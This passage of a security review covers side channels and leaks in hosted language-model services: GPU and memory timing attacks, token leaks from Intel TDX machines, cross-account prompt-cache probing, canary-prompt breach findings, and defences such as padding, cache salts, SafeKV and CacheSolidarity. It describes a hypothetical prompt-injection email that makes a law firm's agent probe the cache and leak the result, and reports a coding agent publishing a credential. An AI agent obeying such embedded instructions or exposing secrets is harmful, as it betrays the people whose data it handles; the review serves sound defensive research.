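- The model was a mixture of experts, and its software ran the experts separately.

The timings would be hard to interpret for an observer who didn't know the exact task. In one test, the average processing times under the two settings differed by only about 83 milliseconds. The two instructions were also fixed sentences of equal length. An operator who worded the same policy differently might produce different timings, and the experiment doesn't show whether the observer would still recognise the setting.

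The observer also slowed the agent down considerably:

| Pause between the observer's measurements | Balanced accuracy | Agent's median processing time |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements | No answer | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 milliseconds | 62.5% | 3.8 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 93.8% | 7.5 seconds |
| None | 95.8% | 11.8 seconds |

An operator would probably notice a threefold slowdown, and measuring less often made the attack only slightly better than guessing.

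Some graphics chips can be divided into partitions with separate computing and memory resources. The observer detected no activity when Fu and colleagues put it in a different partition from the agent. However, the 2024 survey describes a flaw that let two cooperating programs communicate across partitions, which is much easier than spying on a program that isn't cooperating.

### When customers have separate graphics chips

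Two customers who each have their own graphics chip may still share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one customer times how long their chip takes to read from that memory. If a model on the other chip keeps part of its data in main memory, its traffic slows those reads while it is writing an answer.

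The duration of the slowdown gave a good estimate of the answer's length. When the researchers set the lengths, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means a perfectly correct order. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when answers ended on their own. These figures cover only runs in which the observer could tell where each answer began and ended. With the three larger models, the observer could do this in six of nine runs. Answers a second or less apart merged into one.

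The observer could also sometimes tell that the model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals. Detection reached 95.5% balanced accuracy on one very small model but failed on Mistral 7B, which rarely refused the test prompts.

Song and colleagues also tried the attack on vLLM with LMCache, software for commercial servers that can also keep cached work in main memory. Its transfers came in short bursts, and the observer did no better than chance at telling whether the model was active. This result is more useful to cloud customers than the positive ones, which apply mainly to models that constantly move data in and out of main memory, often because they don't fit on their graphics chip.

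### What the host of a confidential machine can still learn

Cloud customers who don't want to trust the company running the physical server, called the host, can rent a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the host can't read it. Intel's version is called TDX. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious host can still recover much of what users type into a model running inside a TDX machine.

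The host still manages the machine's memory. It can temporarily block access to a section of memory, and the processor then notifies the host when the protected software tries to use that section. The host can narrow the access down to 64 bytes by also checking the processor's cache.

When the software splits a prompt into tokens, it looks up pieces of the text in a table, and the host can see which entries it reads. Models based on public ones usually keep the same vocabulary, so the host knows what text each entry contains. *Detokenization Leaks* describes the reverse lookup, which exposes the answer instead of the prompt. The prompt lookups are much easier to interpret, because the host can often identify a single entry, whereas the program on a personal computer could only narrow a token down to hundreds or thousands of possibilities.

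Hornetz and colleagues tested 500 one-sentence questions, observing each one once. They measured how similar the recovered text was to the original by counting the single-character changes needed to correct it, relative to its length. The average similarity was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The host recovered 287 of the questions perfectly with Llama and 316 with Gemma. In another test, which used invented personal details, it recovered complete credit card details in 79% of prompts with Llama and 94% with Gemma.

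These scores apply only once the host has found the table in the protected machine's memory. For Llama, the search took about six hours and 4,000 prompts, and the host would have to repeat it whenever the software restarted. The observation itself was hard to notice, since splitting a question into tokens took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

The tests used a small program on a single processor core, with both models running on the main processor. The researchers argue that moving the model to a graphics chip wouldn't help, because the software would still split the prompt into tokens on the main processor. That is plausible, though a server handling several prompts at once would be a harder target. An agent, however, might give the host several chances to read the same text, because it re-sends its history every round.

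Hornetz and colleagues tested three generations of Intel server processor, and all were vulnerable. Intel responded in an announcement also titled *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the protected machine can prevent this type of attack by following Intel's security guidance. AMD responded in its bulletin on *TDXRay* (2026) that the techniques were already known and that its own version of the technology does not promise to prevent them. Both companies leave the problem to software developers, and a customer who rents a confidential machine to run a standard model may not know about it.

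### Who has the access these attacks need

| Study | Access the observer needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | A program on the same processor core; permission to query the model | A plug-in or another app on the user's computer |
| Xu and colleagues | A program on the same M1 computer; a list of likely words | An app on the user's computer |
| Fu and colleagues | A program in the same part of the graphics chip; the exact task and settings | Another customer on a shared chip |
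| Song and colleagues | A program on another chip that uses the same memory controller | A customer renting another chip in the server |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Control of the physical server | The cloud company, or someone who has broken into its systems |

*TDXRay* presents the clearest case of a practical exposure. The attack requires access that the host has by definition, and the host is the party a confidential machine should keep out. The attack changes little for customers on ordinary virtual machines, because their host could read the memory directly.

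*PolicySniff* is a proof of concept. Its observer learns only which of two known settings is active, and must already know the model, the settings and every task, which an outsider seldom would. The attack through main memory needs less inside knowledge, so it is a more realistic concern for people who rent graphics chips in a shared server, but it reveals only a few answer lengths, which give away very little about a sensitive task. Someone who merely buys access to the same model service as the victim cannot carry out either attack.

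The risk to local users depends on what else the observer's program can do. A program running under the user's own account can often open the agent's files and saved conversations, and then it doesn't need a side channel. The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* matters more when the operating system blocks access to those files, such as when the program runs under another account on a shared workstation. Even then, the program can't collect the examples it needs for the attack if the software that isolates it also blocks access to the local model.

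## Measurements of services in commercial use

One customer's probe can reveal another's prompt only if the provider lets them share a prefix cache. Sun and Xiao cite a 2025 audit by Gu and colleagues that found sharing between users on seven of 17 commercial APIs, the interfaces through which programs send prompts to a model. Providers then restricted sharing to within a single account, which can mean an organisation, a workspace or a project.

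The audit showed that the condition that the laboratory attacks relied on existed in paid services. It counted services rather than customers, so it doesn't show how many people the sharing put at risk.

### Testing a service from outside

Customers can test whether two accounts share a cache by timing replies, even though they can't inspect the provider's cache. One account sends a long prompt, and then a second account sends a prompt with the same opening. If the second account gets its reply sooner than it does for text that nobody has sent before, the two accounts probably share a cache.

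The tester has to rule out luck, because response times vary even when accounts share no cache. If a tester times five possible hits and five certain misses on a service where the accounts share nothing, the ten delays come in random order, and the chance that all five possible hits are faster than all five misses is 1 in 252. An audit of 17 such services would produce at least one false finding about 6.5% of the time. With ten of each, the chance for one service falls to 1 in 184,756. On a busy service the delays for hits and misses overlap, so an audit needs more measurements and a test that allows for some overlap.

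It is harder to show that a service does not share a cache between accounts. Even with a shared cache, the second account's prompt may get no speedup because it went to a different machine or because the cache had already dropped the first account's prompt. A sensible control is to send the same prompt twice from one account. If the repeat is no faster, the test could not have detected sharing between accounts.

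In April 2026, obormot (2026), in *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, published a tool for customers who want to test their own provider with two accounts. The blog post gives no results for any commercial service. It reports trials on a laptop and on a rented graphics chip, where one program played the victim and another tried five guesses at the victim's instructions:

| | Laptop, running llama.cpp | Rented chip, running vLLM |
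|---|---|---|
| Length of the victim's instructions | 743 tokens | 619 tokens |
| Median delay, miss | 195 ms | 120 ms |
| Median delay, hit | 11 ms | 69 ms |
| The correct guess | 45 ms | 76 ms |
| The four wrong guesses | 268–276 ms | 133–136 ms |

The correct guess was the fastest both times. That alone is weak evidence, since with five guesses it would be fastest by chance a fifth of the time. The size of the gap between it and the wrong guesses is more convincing, because the wrong guesses were all within a few milliseconds of one another.

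The trials also show why a tester can't assume that a rule for telling hits from misses on one service will work on another. On the laptop, obormot counted any delay below half the median delay for a miss as a hit. On the rented chip, that threshold would be 60 milliseconds, and the rule would have classed the correct guess as a miss. Both machines were lightly loaded, and Abu Bakar's measurements on a working server suggest that matches this short become much harder to detect once other customers are active.

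To measure a guess again, obormot's post suggests either waiting for the cache to drop it or using a fresh key. The fresh key would mislead a tester in the case that matters, when accounts share a cache, because the second key's probe will hit the text that the first key's probe left there.

The post lists five widely used programs for running models (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, TensorRT-LLM and LMCache) that by default look up cached work by its tokens alone, regardless of whose request produced it. A small hosting company that ran one of them with its default settings and put several customers on the same server would be sharing a cache between them, perhaps unintentionally.

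According to obormot, providers are slow to separate customers because sharing makes their services faster and cheaper. But separation may reduce capacity only slightly. In Sun and Xiao's tests, a cluster with separate caches for each account handled 94.5% as much work at full load as one that shared everything. Sun and Xiao's account of providers restricting sharing and obormot's complaint about defaults can both be right if the large companies have changed their settings and some smaller ones have not. Gu and colleagues' audit predates the change, and obormot tested no providers, so neither shows how many services still share caches between customers.

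### Whether other customers' requests give anything away

Separate caches stop a probe from hitting another customer's text, but a hit can still be detected indirectly. It saves the server work, so requests waiting behind it start sooner, and an observer who sends unrelated requests might notice the difference. This has worked in laboratory setups, and Sun and Xiao tested whether it could also work on large commercial services.

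They began with an easier task for the observer, noticing that another request exists at all. Load visibility is the observer's advantage in telling, from a given set of unrelated requests alone, whether some other request was present. As before, an advantage of zero means guessing and one means certainty.

In each trial, one request had either a long prompt or a 64-token prompt, chosen at random. The researchers sent other 64-token requests just before and after it and tried to tell from the delays which prompt it had. All the text was random and new, so no request used the cache.

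| Service and model | Advantage from the request's own delay | Advantage from the next request's delay | 95% upper bound for the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The negative estimates mean that guesses based on the next request were very slightly worse than chance. Even at the highest upper bound, 0.037, an observer would be right only 51.9% of the time. Measurement noise alone could have produced bounds of 0.028 in the Anthropic run and 0.055 to 0.072 in the other two, so the table shows no sign of a real effect. The most likely reason is that a large provider has many machines, so one more request makes little difference to any one unrelated user.

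The strong results for a request's own delay are not a leak in themselves, since senders already know how long their prompts are. They are the control, and show that a customer's timings were precise enough to detect the extra work. They also have a less comfortable implication. If a customer's probe could still hit a stranger's cached text of similar length, the delay would probably give the hit away. On these services, customers depend on the separation between accounts, because the ordinary variation in response times would not protect a very long text. (The prompts in these runs had at least 98,000 tokens. A short question would be far harder to detect.)

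### From load visibility to cache hits

The measurements concern long and short prompts, whereas an observer of a cache wants to tell a hit from a miss. Sun and Xiao connect the two with a theorem. Take one request and consider three cases: it hits the cache (*h*), it misses (*m*), or nobody sends it (0). Let *O* stand for everything the observer sees of *other* requests in each case. Load visibility is the total variation distance between a case with the request and the case without it:

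Λ*ₕ* = TV(*Oₕ*, *O*₀) and Λ*ₘ* = TV(*Oₘ*, *O*₀)

The theorem is that

TV(*Oₕ*, *Oₘ*) ≤ Λ*ₕ* + Λ*ₘ*

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The total variation distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances from a third, which here is the distribution without the request. If a hit and a miss each look almost the same as no request, they must look almost the same as each other. The result holds however the server orders its queue.

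Using the largest measured bound, 0.037, for both terms limits the observer's advantage to at most 0.074. An observer guessing whether a request hit or missed the cache would then be right at most 53.7% of the time.

For this last step, Sun and Xiao explicitly assume that an extra request is at least as easy to notice as the one under attack if it follows the same route and needs at least as much computation. That seems reasonable for a server that handles requests in order of arrival, as in their model, but it could fail on a server that moves cache hits ahead of other requests. PromptPeek, the attack by Wu and colleagues, relied on SGLang doing this. There, a hit could disturb other requests more than a long new prompt that stays in order. Sun and Xiao also tried other routes, including some where the surrounding requests shared a cached opening with the one they were trying to detect,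 and again found nothing beyond noise.

The test measured only the delay before the first token, for one model from each company, on the routes and days the researchers chose. Its results put an upper limit on what an observer can learn from one surrounding request. If the true advantage were 0.037, a majority vote over 1,001 independent trials would be right about 88% of the time. But the observer would need the other customer to repeat the same request a thousand times, and the estimates give no reason to think the effect exists.

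The measurements also don't limit what an observer can learn by combining the delay of their own probe with the delays of other requests. A second part of the theorem covers this case, but it depends on the probability that the probe changes *anything* the observer sees of the other requests. That probability can be higher than the load visibility, so the bounds in the table don't apply to it.

Every prompt in the main test was new, so the results don't show whether accounts share a cache. A service could pass this test and still fail an audit like the one by Gu and colleagues.

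### Who still shares a cache

A separate cache for each account protects strangers from one another if the people who share an account trust each other. Sun and Xiao describe three situations in which separate caches don't provide this protection.

Some relays and resellers send all their customers' requests to a model through one account, so separating accounts does not protect those customers from one another. The document summariser that Song and colleagues built on DeepSeek's commercial service had this weakness.

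People may not know that they are in this position, because app developers rarely disclose whose account their app uses, and a request can pass through more than one intermediary before it reaches a model.

Within a company, a shared cache is a risk mainly when agents use it. Sharing hardly matters when people write every request themselves, but an agent sends requests that nobody reviews and reads web pages and emails from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. For example, a law firm might run two agents on the same account, one to answer enquiries and one to work on mergers. A malicious email could tell the first agent to test whether anyone at the firm had recently loaded a particular company's filings, and to put the answer in its reply. The sender would learn about work that the first agent had no permission to see.

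The third case is a stolen key. A thief can use it to run up charges and to probe the owner's cache. If the key gives no access to stored conversations, probing may be the thief's only way to learn what the owner has been sending.

Observers in these positions may not need to time anything. Sun and Xiao point out that a service's reply can include the number of tokens that came from the cache, and that cached tokens cost less. An observer who reads that number or the bill can detect cache hits without the noise that affected the timing attacks, even when the server is busy.

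The observer still needs the exact text to test, so the method is more useful for confirming a suspicion about a known document than for reading a colleague's questions. Sun and Xiao note that vLLM, SGLang and the hosting company Fireworks let a customer restrict cache reuse, down to a single request.

### How few companies stand in front of agents' tools

The studies of encrypted traffic assume that someone can observe it. Dangol's survey of the Model Context Protocol registry suggests that a few companies can. It found that 75% of 1,424 endpoints were behind Cloudflare, Amazon or Google, with 42% behind Cloudflare alone, and that the ten largest companies accounted for 92%.

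If an agent used three tools, and each had an independent 42% chance of being behind Cloudflare, Cloudflare would handle traffic for at least one of them in about 80% of runs and for all three in about 7%. To combine the traffic from different tools, Cloudflare would have to work out which calls came from the same agent.

These figures count addresses and don't measure how much each one is used. Dangol infers that a company in front of 42% of endpoints sees a large fraction of the connections between agents and tools, but this follows only if the endpoints are about equally busy. A few popular tools could easily receive most of the calls, and the company hosting them would see far more than its share of addresses suggests. Dangol also describes the registry as a snapshot of a fast-moving and partly experimental field, and treats the percentages as indicative.

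The survey establishes opportunity. It contains no evidence that any of these companies analyses agents' traffic to find out what their users are doing.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Stored prompts are easier to investigate than silent observation because researchers can plant decoy secrets in them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the industrial security company Dragos did this with two million prompts and found break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts and privacy settings that had been ignored.

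KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos sent canary prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and login details, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Amazon's cloud service recorded every attempt to use the keys. Since each key appeared in only one prompt, anyone who tried it must have obtained that prompt, and Dragos could look up which model, intermediary and privacy setting it had used for that prompt.

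The prompts also helped Dragos trace where requests went. Each linked to an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the request. Slightly malformed requests produced error messages in which each intermediary wrapped the error from the one behind it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

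In the largest break-in, intruders took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. Some keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the intruders were copying requests as they arrived. None of the three providers knew about its break-in until Dragos told it. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and that Dragos considers it almost certain the intruders copied those too.

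In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store the prompt. The setting covers only the provider's own behaviour, so it doesn't prevent an intruder from copying the request on the way in.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in because sellers on one marketplace switched on logging and kept what customers sent. The marketplace sends each request to whichever seller offers the model most cheaply. Dragos traced some of the sellers to home internet connections. One person in France took the passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them. KBY Technologies also reports that an intermediary was quietly passing some of its traffic to this marketplace, so customers could have ended up there without choosing to.

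Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory, which it didn't name, had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, since a security scanner may open links automatically. In a stronger case, someone posted a prompt's link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy.

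According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary on anoni.net, the AI company MiniMax announced on 24 November that its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for no retention, and had automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax said it had switched this off for the routes it had identified and deleted the saved links. It also said that, in the requests it checked, it found no disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders beyond the opening of links. Dragos did not name its laboratory, so readers can't tell whether such monitoring explains any of the findings above.

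OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many outside providers, described its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It said the tests had shown no breach of OpenRouter itself. It has not named the three providers it removed, and neither company has said whether they are the three that intruders broke into.

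The experiment doesn't give a rate of theft, because the published accounts don't say how many providers Dragos tested. It probably also undercounts thefts, because someone who copied a prompt but never opened the links or used the keys would have left no trace in Dragos's records.

### Breaches that exposed prompts and agents' logs

Several companies disclosed incidents in November 2026. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's servers, then reached other systems. The intruder retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. Two customers' keys had also appeared in logs, and NEAR AI cancelled those keys. Developers can also expose credentials by publishing an agent's session log, for example to report a fault.

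NEAR AI adds that on 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, even those in its confidential mode. Confidential machines protect much less against someone who takes over the software that reads the prompts than against the host.

In another incident, Together AI, which runs models for other companies, saved samples of customers' prompts while testing its software, mostly on four days in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's programming agents then put a credential for the private collection of samples into a public code repository. An outsider used that credential to download the samples, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

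A user can also be several companies away from the one that loses the data. Fireworks disclosed a second incident, also in November, in which the exposed material included conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*).

In all of these breaches, the intruders, sellers and employees had the text itself and did not infer it from timing or size. In the work on side channels in live services described so far, researchers timed their own requests or recorded their own traffic. None of it documents an attacker using a timing or traffic channel against a real customer.

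That is limited reassurance, because planted secrets can't detect a side channel, even in principle. An observer who reads token lengths or tests guesses against a cache recovers predictable text and common topics, but a random key is about as unpredictable as text can be. The observer could correctly conclude that someone was asking about a broken lease without ever learning the key, and so would never try it. A carrier that only records packets also sends nothing that a provider could find in its logs. Break-ins come to light because thieves use what they steal, but an observer who only wants to know what someone is working on doesn't need to use the information in a way that others would notice.

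## Tests of defences

Side-channel observers leave few traces, so a defence has to be in place before anyone attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues rewrote tool calls, which changes the text that a search company receives. Carriers and co-tenants instead measure sizes and delays, and disguising these requires sending more data, slowing the system down or using more computing capacity.

### Disguising a streamed reply

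McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways of disguising encrypted replies in their Whisper Leak experiment. Random padding adds text of random length to each message, so the message's size no longer reveals the length of its token. Batching sends several tokens together, which leaves an observer fewer message sizes and gaps between messages to compare. Packet injection mixes dummy messages with the real ones.

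The padding test used newly recorded traffic, and the tests of the other two defences used recordings altered to simulate them. The table uses the same score as the main test, where 100% is perfect.

| Defence | Service | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, run by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in every message |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, run by OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
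| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini, run by OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for their summary because the defences worked poorly on it, so these are unfavourable cases. Against an observer that used only sizes, injection cut the attack's score on xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%, but it made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the simulation, batches of five removed most of the risk for most models. But Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models actually sent about four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% on them. A provider would need to test its own service instead of relying on a general rule about batch size.

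Random padding still leaks so much information partly because the random amounts average out. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 15 characters to each of the 400 messages in a reply, with every amount equally likely. An observer can then learn little about a token from the size of its message. But the padding totals about 3,000 characters, give or take about 180 in 95% of replies. If the answer has 1,800 characters, the observer can estimate its length to within about 10%. Padding also leaves the number of messages and their timing unchanged.

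Providers mostly chose padding. OpenAI added a field of random text to its streamed replies, Microsoft did the same on its Azure service, and Mistral added a similar field. Cloudflare had already introduced random padding after Weiss and colleagues published their token-length attack.

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, despite a score of 92.9% with padding. The main Whisper Leak test offers some support. The same model scored 93.4% there without padding, yet if one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic, an observer that caught a fifth of those conversations would have been right in only about 1.5% of its alarms. However, the model's unprotected score differed by about four points between the two tests, nearly as much as padding changed it. Supporting Microsoft's claim would require an estimate of false alarms on rare topics with padding on, which McDonald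 and Bar Or don't give.

Users can also turn off streaming, as Microsoft suggests. This makes a chatbot feel slow, but it would inconvenience an agent's user much less, since most of the model's replies go to the agent's software.

### Hiding an agent's workflow

Dangol tested defences for the messages that agents send one another. With fresh identifiers, an agent uses a new address for each run. Padding and pacing turn every message into blocks of equal size and send them at fixed intervals. Cover traffic adds dummy blocks until every run looks equally long.

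Fresh identifiers alone barely changed the observer's 67% accuracy on Dangol's recordings of real agents, because the addresses had revealed little. Padding and pacing without fresh identifiers reduced accuracy to about 47%. With all three defences, the observer did no better than guessing.

That result probably overstates the protection, because it comes from the merged recordings, which hide most of the differences in message counts. A stricter test used six kinds of constructed workflow, with sizes and delays measured on a live connection. The observer trained on protected traffic, tried several classifiers and could use features that padding doesn't remove, such as the number of messages. Random guessing among the six kinds would be right 17% of the time.

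| Defence | Observer's accuracy | Data sent, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1× |
| Sizes rounded up to a few standard values | 99% | 1.5× |
| Some dummy packets, in the style of FRONT | 98% | 1.2× |
| Padding, pacing and fresh identifiers | 37% | 4.9× |
| Constant-rate cover traffic | 23% | 16.2× |
| Constant-rate cover traffic and fresh identifiers | 17% | 16.2× |

The low-overhead defences achieved almost nothing. Padding messages to a fixed size, for example, hides their length but not their number, recipients, order or timing. If a payment takes four messages and a contract review takes nine, an observer can still tell them apart by counting messages, even if the agents pad every message to 1,000 bytes.

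These clues overlap, so removing one leaves the others. With only one kind of clue, Dangol's classifier was right 100% of the time using identifiers, 84% using timing, 68% using the amount of data, and 45% using the number and order of messages. Removing any one kind from the full set lowered its accuracy by at most six percentage points. The last step adds so much overhead because hiding the number of messages in the example would require at least five dummy messages for the payment, and every other workflow would have to match the longest one.

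Anonymity networks still let an observer close to the agent see the sizes and number of messages. Tor, which relays traffic through several volunteers' computers, made a workflow 22 times slower, and the observer was still right 98% of the time, or 65% with fresh identifiers. Nym, which also mixes different users' messages, made it 32 times slower, and the observer was right 97% of the time, or 73% with fresh identifiers. With Dangol's padding and pacing, a workflow took 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.26 seconds without protection.

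Oblivious HTTP is an internet standard that splits knowledge between two companies, so that one knows who sent a request and the other knows what it contains. With Oblivious HTTP alone, the observer was 65% accurate. Adding padding reduced this to 52%, and adding cover traffic and fresh identifiers reduced it to 30%, with 13 times the data and 11 times the delay. Dangol attributes the remaining accuracy to tiny timing differences on the single machine that ran the test. Accuracy fell to chance when the classifier did not use timing, but nobody has shown that delays on a real network would hide those differences.

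One company can do little by itself. In a simulated network, the attack's accuracy didn't fall at all when only a quarter of the parties adopted padding, pacing and fresh identifiers, because a partly protected workflow is itself a recognisable pattern. Accuracy was still 91% when half of the parties adopted these defences, and 79% when three-quarters did.

A company mainly worried about interference may not need the most expensive defence. With padding, pacing and fresh identifiers, the observer still named the right workflow 37.5% of the time on the live connection, but its capture ratio was only 0.02. It was no longer reliable on the few runs it was surest of, which are the ones it would act on. In Dangol's staged races, padding cut the observer's success from nearly 100% to between 18% and 53%, depending on the version, and each result was within three percentage points of guessing.

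### Separating customers' caches

A provider can stop customers from probing one another's prompts by never reusing one customer's cached work for another. This reduces capacity more when customers have more text in common. Sun and Xiao found only a small loss with separate accounts when customers mostly reused their own text. When many customers used the same documents, the cluster handled only 80.2% as much work as with full sharing.

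Giving each user a separate cache slows larger models more, because they take longer to recompute a prompt. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion.

Storing work in larger blocks does not replace separation. Addagada (2026) calculates in *Governing the KV Cache* that an observer trying to find an unknown block of 16 tokens would face about 10⁸³ possibilities. If the block comes from a known form and only an eight-digit account number is missing, the number of possibilities falls to 10⁸. An observer can check whether one particular account number is in the cache with a single request, however large the blocks are.

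Addagada's system, KVGov, separates customers with a secret salt, a value mixed into the labels under which the server files its stored work. Servers such as vLLM normally calculate each block's label from the block's tokens and the label of the block before it. KVGov changes the first label:

*s* = HMAC(*key*, *customer*)

*h*₀ = *H*(*s*, *block*₀), and then *hⱼ* = *H*(*hⱼ*₋₁, *blockⱼ*)

*H* is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code that is impractical to reverse or to reproduce from a different input. HMAC is a hash that also needs a secret key, which only the server has. Because each label depends on the one before, changing the first changes them all. Two customers who send the same text get different labels, so one customer's probe can't find the other's entry. The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. According to *CacheSolidarity*, vLLM's developers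 added an optional salt setting after the timing leak appeared in a public register of vulnerabilities.

In 1,000 simulated trials, three attacks succeeded every time without KVGov and never with it. Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works, and that the security claim depends on the hash function. Experiments on a real server confirmed the timing difference (about 150 milliseconds for a cache miss and 33 for a hit) but did not include an attack on a protected server.

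Among the weaker defences, clearing the cache at the end of each session still let two of the attacks succeed in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials. Adding random delays cut one attack to under 1% and had no effect on the other, because the simulation let that observer see directly whether it had a cache hit. A real observer could see this too if the service reported how many tokens came from the cache.

Salts don't protect a semantic cache, because it doesn't look up entries by label. The provider has to give each customer a separate index instead. Salts also don't restore any of the lost performance.

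To recover some of the time saved by sharing, Addagada proposes adding the salt only where customers' prompts start to differ. If 2,000 of a prompt's 2,119 tokens are common instructions, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time that full sharing saves, or 63% with 1,500 common tokens. Nobody has built or measured this version. Cache hits on the common instructions would still be visible, revealing when people use a particular agent.

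### Sharing only part of the cache

Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to share cached text that contains nothing private. Each new cache block starts private, so only its creator can get a hit on it. A checker then examines the block's text in the background and opens the block to everyone if it finds nothing sensitive.

The checker has three stages. The first matches fixed patterns, such as those for phone numbers, and was only 37% to 39% accurate in tests. The second, a small language model, was about 97% accurate on ordinary examples but only about 50% on longer prompts where the context made the text sensitive. In the third, the main model rechecks doubtful cases along with the recent conversation, and DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% accurate in this role. The main model receives only the cases where the small model has low confidence, fewer than 8% of requests, so the small model's confident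 mistakes go uncorrected at this point.

SafeKV also checks for probing after it has made a block available to other users. It divides the number of different users by the number of hits, so 20 hits from two users give a ratio of 0.1. Repeated probing lowers the ratio, and SafeKV then makes the block private again. In a test, this left the observer able to do no better than guess. But the paper describes the rule inconsistently, giving the warning sign as an unusually high ratio in one place and an unusually low one in another. An observer with many accounts could also keep the ratio high, and early probes succeed before the rule takes effect.

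In more than 94% of the test periods across several models, the observer could not reliably tell cache hits from misses on sensitive text. The system handled 1.36 to 2.66 times as much work as one with a separate cache for each user.

*CacheSolidarity* describes a system of the same name that responds to how customers use cached text, regardless of what the text means. The server records who created each cache entry. When a second customer gets a hit on an entry, the server flags it, and from then on other customers can't reuse the original owner's text beyond that point. Someone testing names in a known template gets one useful guess, because the first hit triggers the flag.

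The paper proves that an observer learns nothing about other customers' text from cache hits and misses unless the secret is in the first entry or the observer's first guess is right. In four collections of real prompts, up to 1.35% of the prompts had a secret in the first entry, and between 1.5% and 5% were exposed by a correct first guess. The guesses came from BERT, a language model from 2018, so a newer model might guess right more often. The system protected 96.1% of prompts, compared with 97.0% for the paper's own version of SafeKV. On average, the time to first token was within about 10% of the time with full sharing.

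An optional switch turns the protection off when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses take about the same time. That would be unsafe on a service that reports the number of cached tokens, because the number is still visible when the server is busy.

*CacheSolidarity* criticises SafeKV for missing indirect disclosures, such as "I pick up insulin weekly", and for the computation its checker needs. Chu and colleagues point out that the checker runs in the background, so a slow check delays sharing but not the reply. In the *CacheSolidarity* tests, the delay still mattered because the cache sometimes dropped text before the check finished. But most of those tests ran the checker on the same chip as the main model. When the checker had its own chip, SafeKV performed nearly as well. The tests also used a version of SafeKV rebuilt from its description, because its code was not public.

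Sun and Xiao make a more basic objection to systems that learn from reuse. They argue that an observer usually gets only one useful probe per text, so these systems block later probes that the observer doesn't need. *CacheSolidarity* replies that a first guess is rarely right.

Each side assumes a different observer. Someone guessing a patient's name will usually be wrong the first time. A law firm's rival that already has a company's public filing doesn't need to guess, and will learn from its first probe whether the firm has loaded the document. SafeKV might not help the firm either, because its checker could well classify a public filing as safe to share.

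### Delaying a hit

A provider could instead let customers share everything and delay the faster replies. Chu and colleagues object that response times vary so much that the provider would have to delay cache hits until they took almost as long as the slowest misses, which would waste the benefit of the cache. Sun and Xiao's system, Isonomy, avoids part of this waste by delaying each hit only until the request would have finished without the cache. The customer loses the quick reply, but the chip can use the saved time for other requests.

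Suppose a probe spends 0.3 seconds in a queue (the numbers are invented). On a miss, the server needs another 0.8 seconds to process the prompt, so the reply is ready after about 1.1 seconds. On a hit, it needs only another 0.1 seconds. Isonomy predicts the 1.1 seconds from the queue and the length of the prompt, then sets a release time of 1.15 seconds, before which no reply to this request may leave.

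| Case | Reply ready | Reply released |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.40 s | 1.15 s |
| Ordinary miss | 1.10 s | 1.15 s |
| Unusually slow miss | 1.18 s | 1.18 s |

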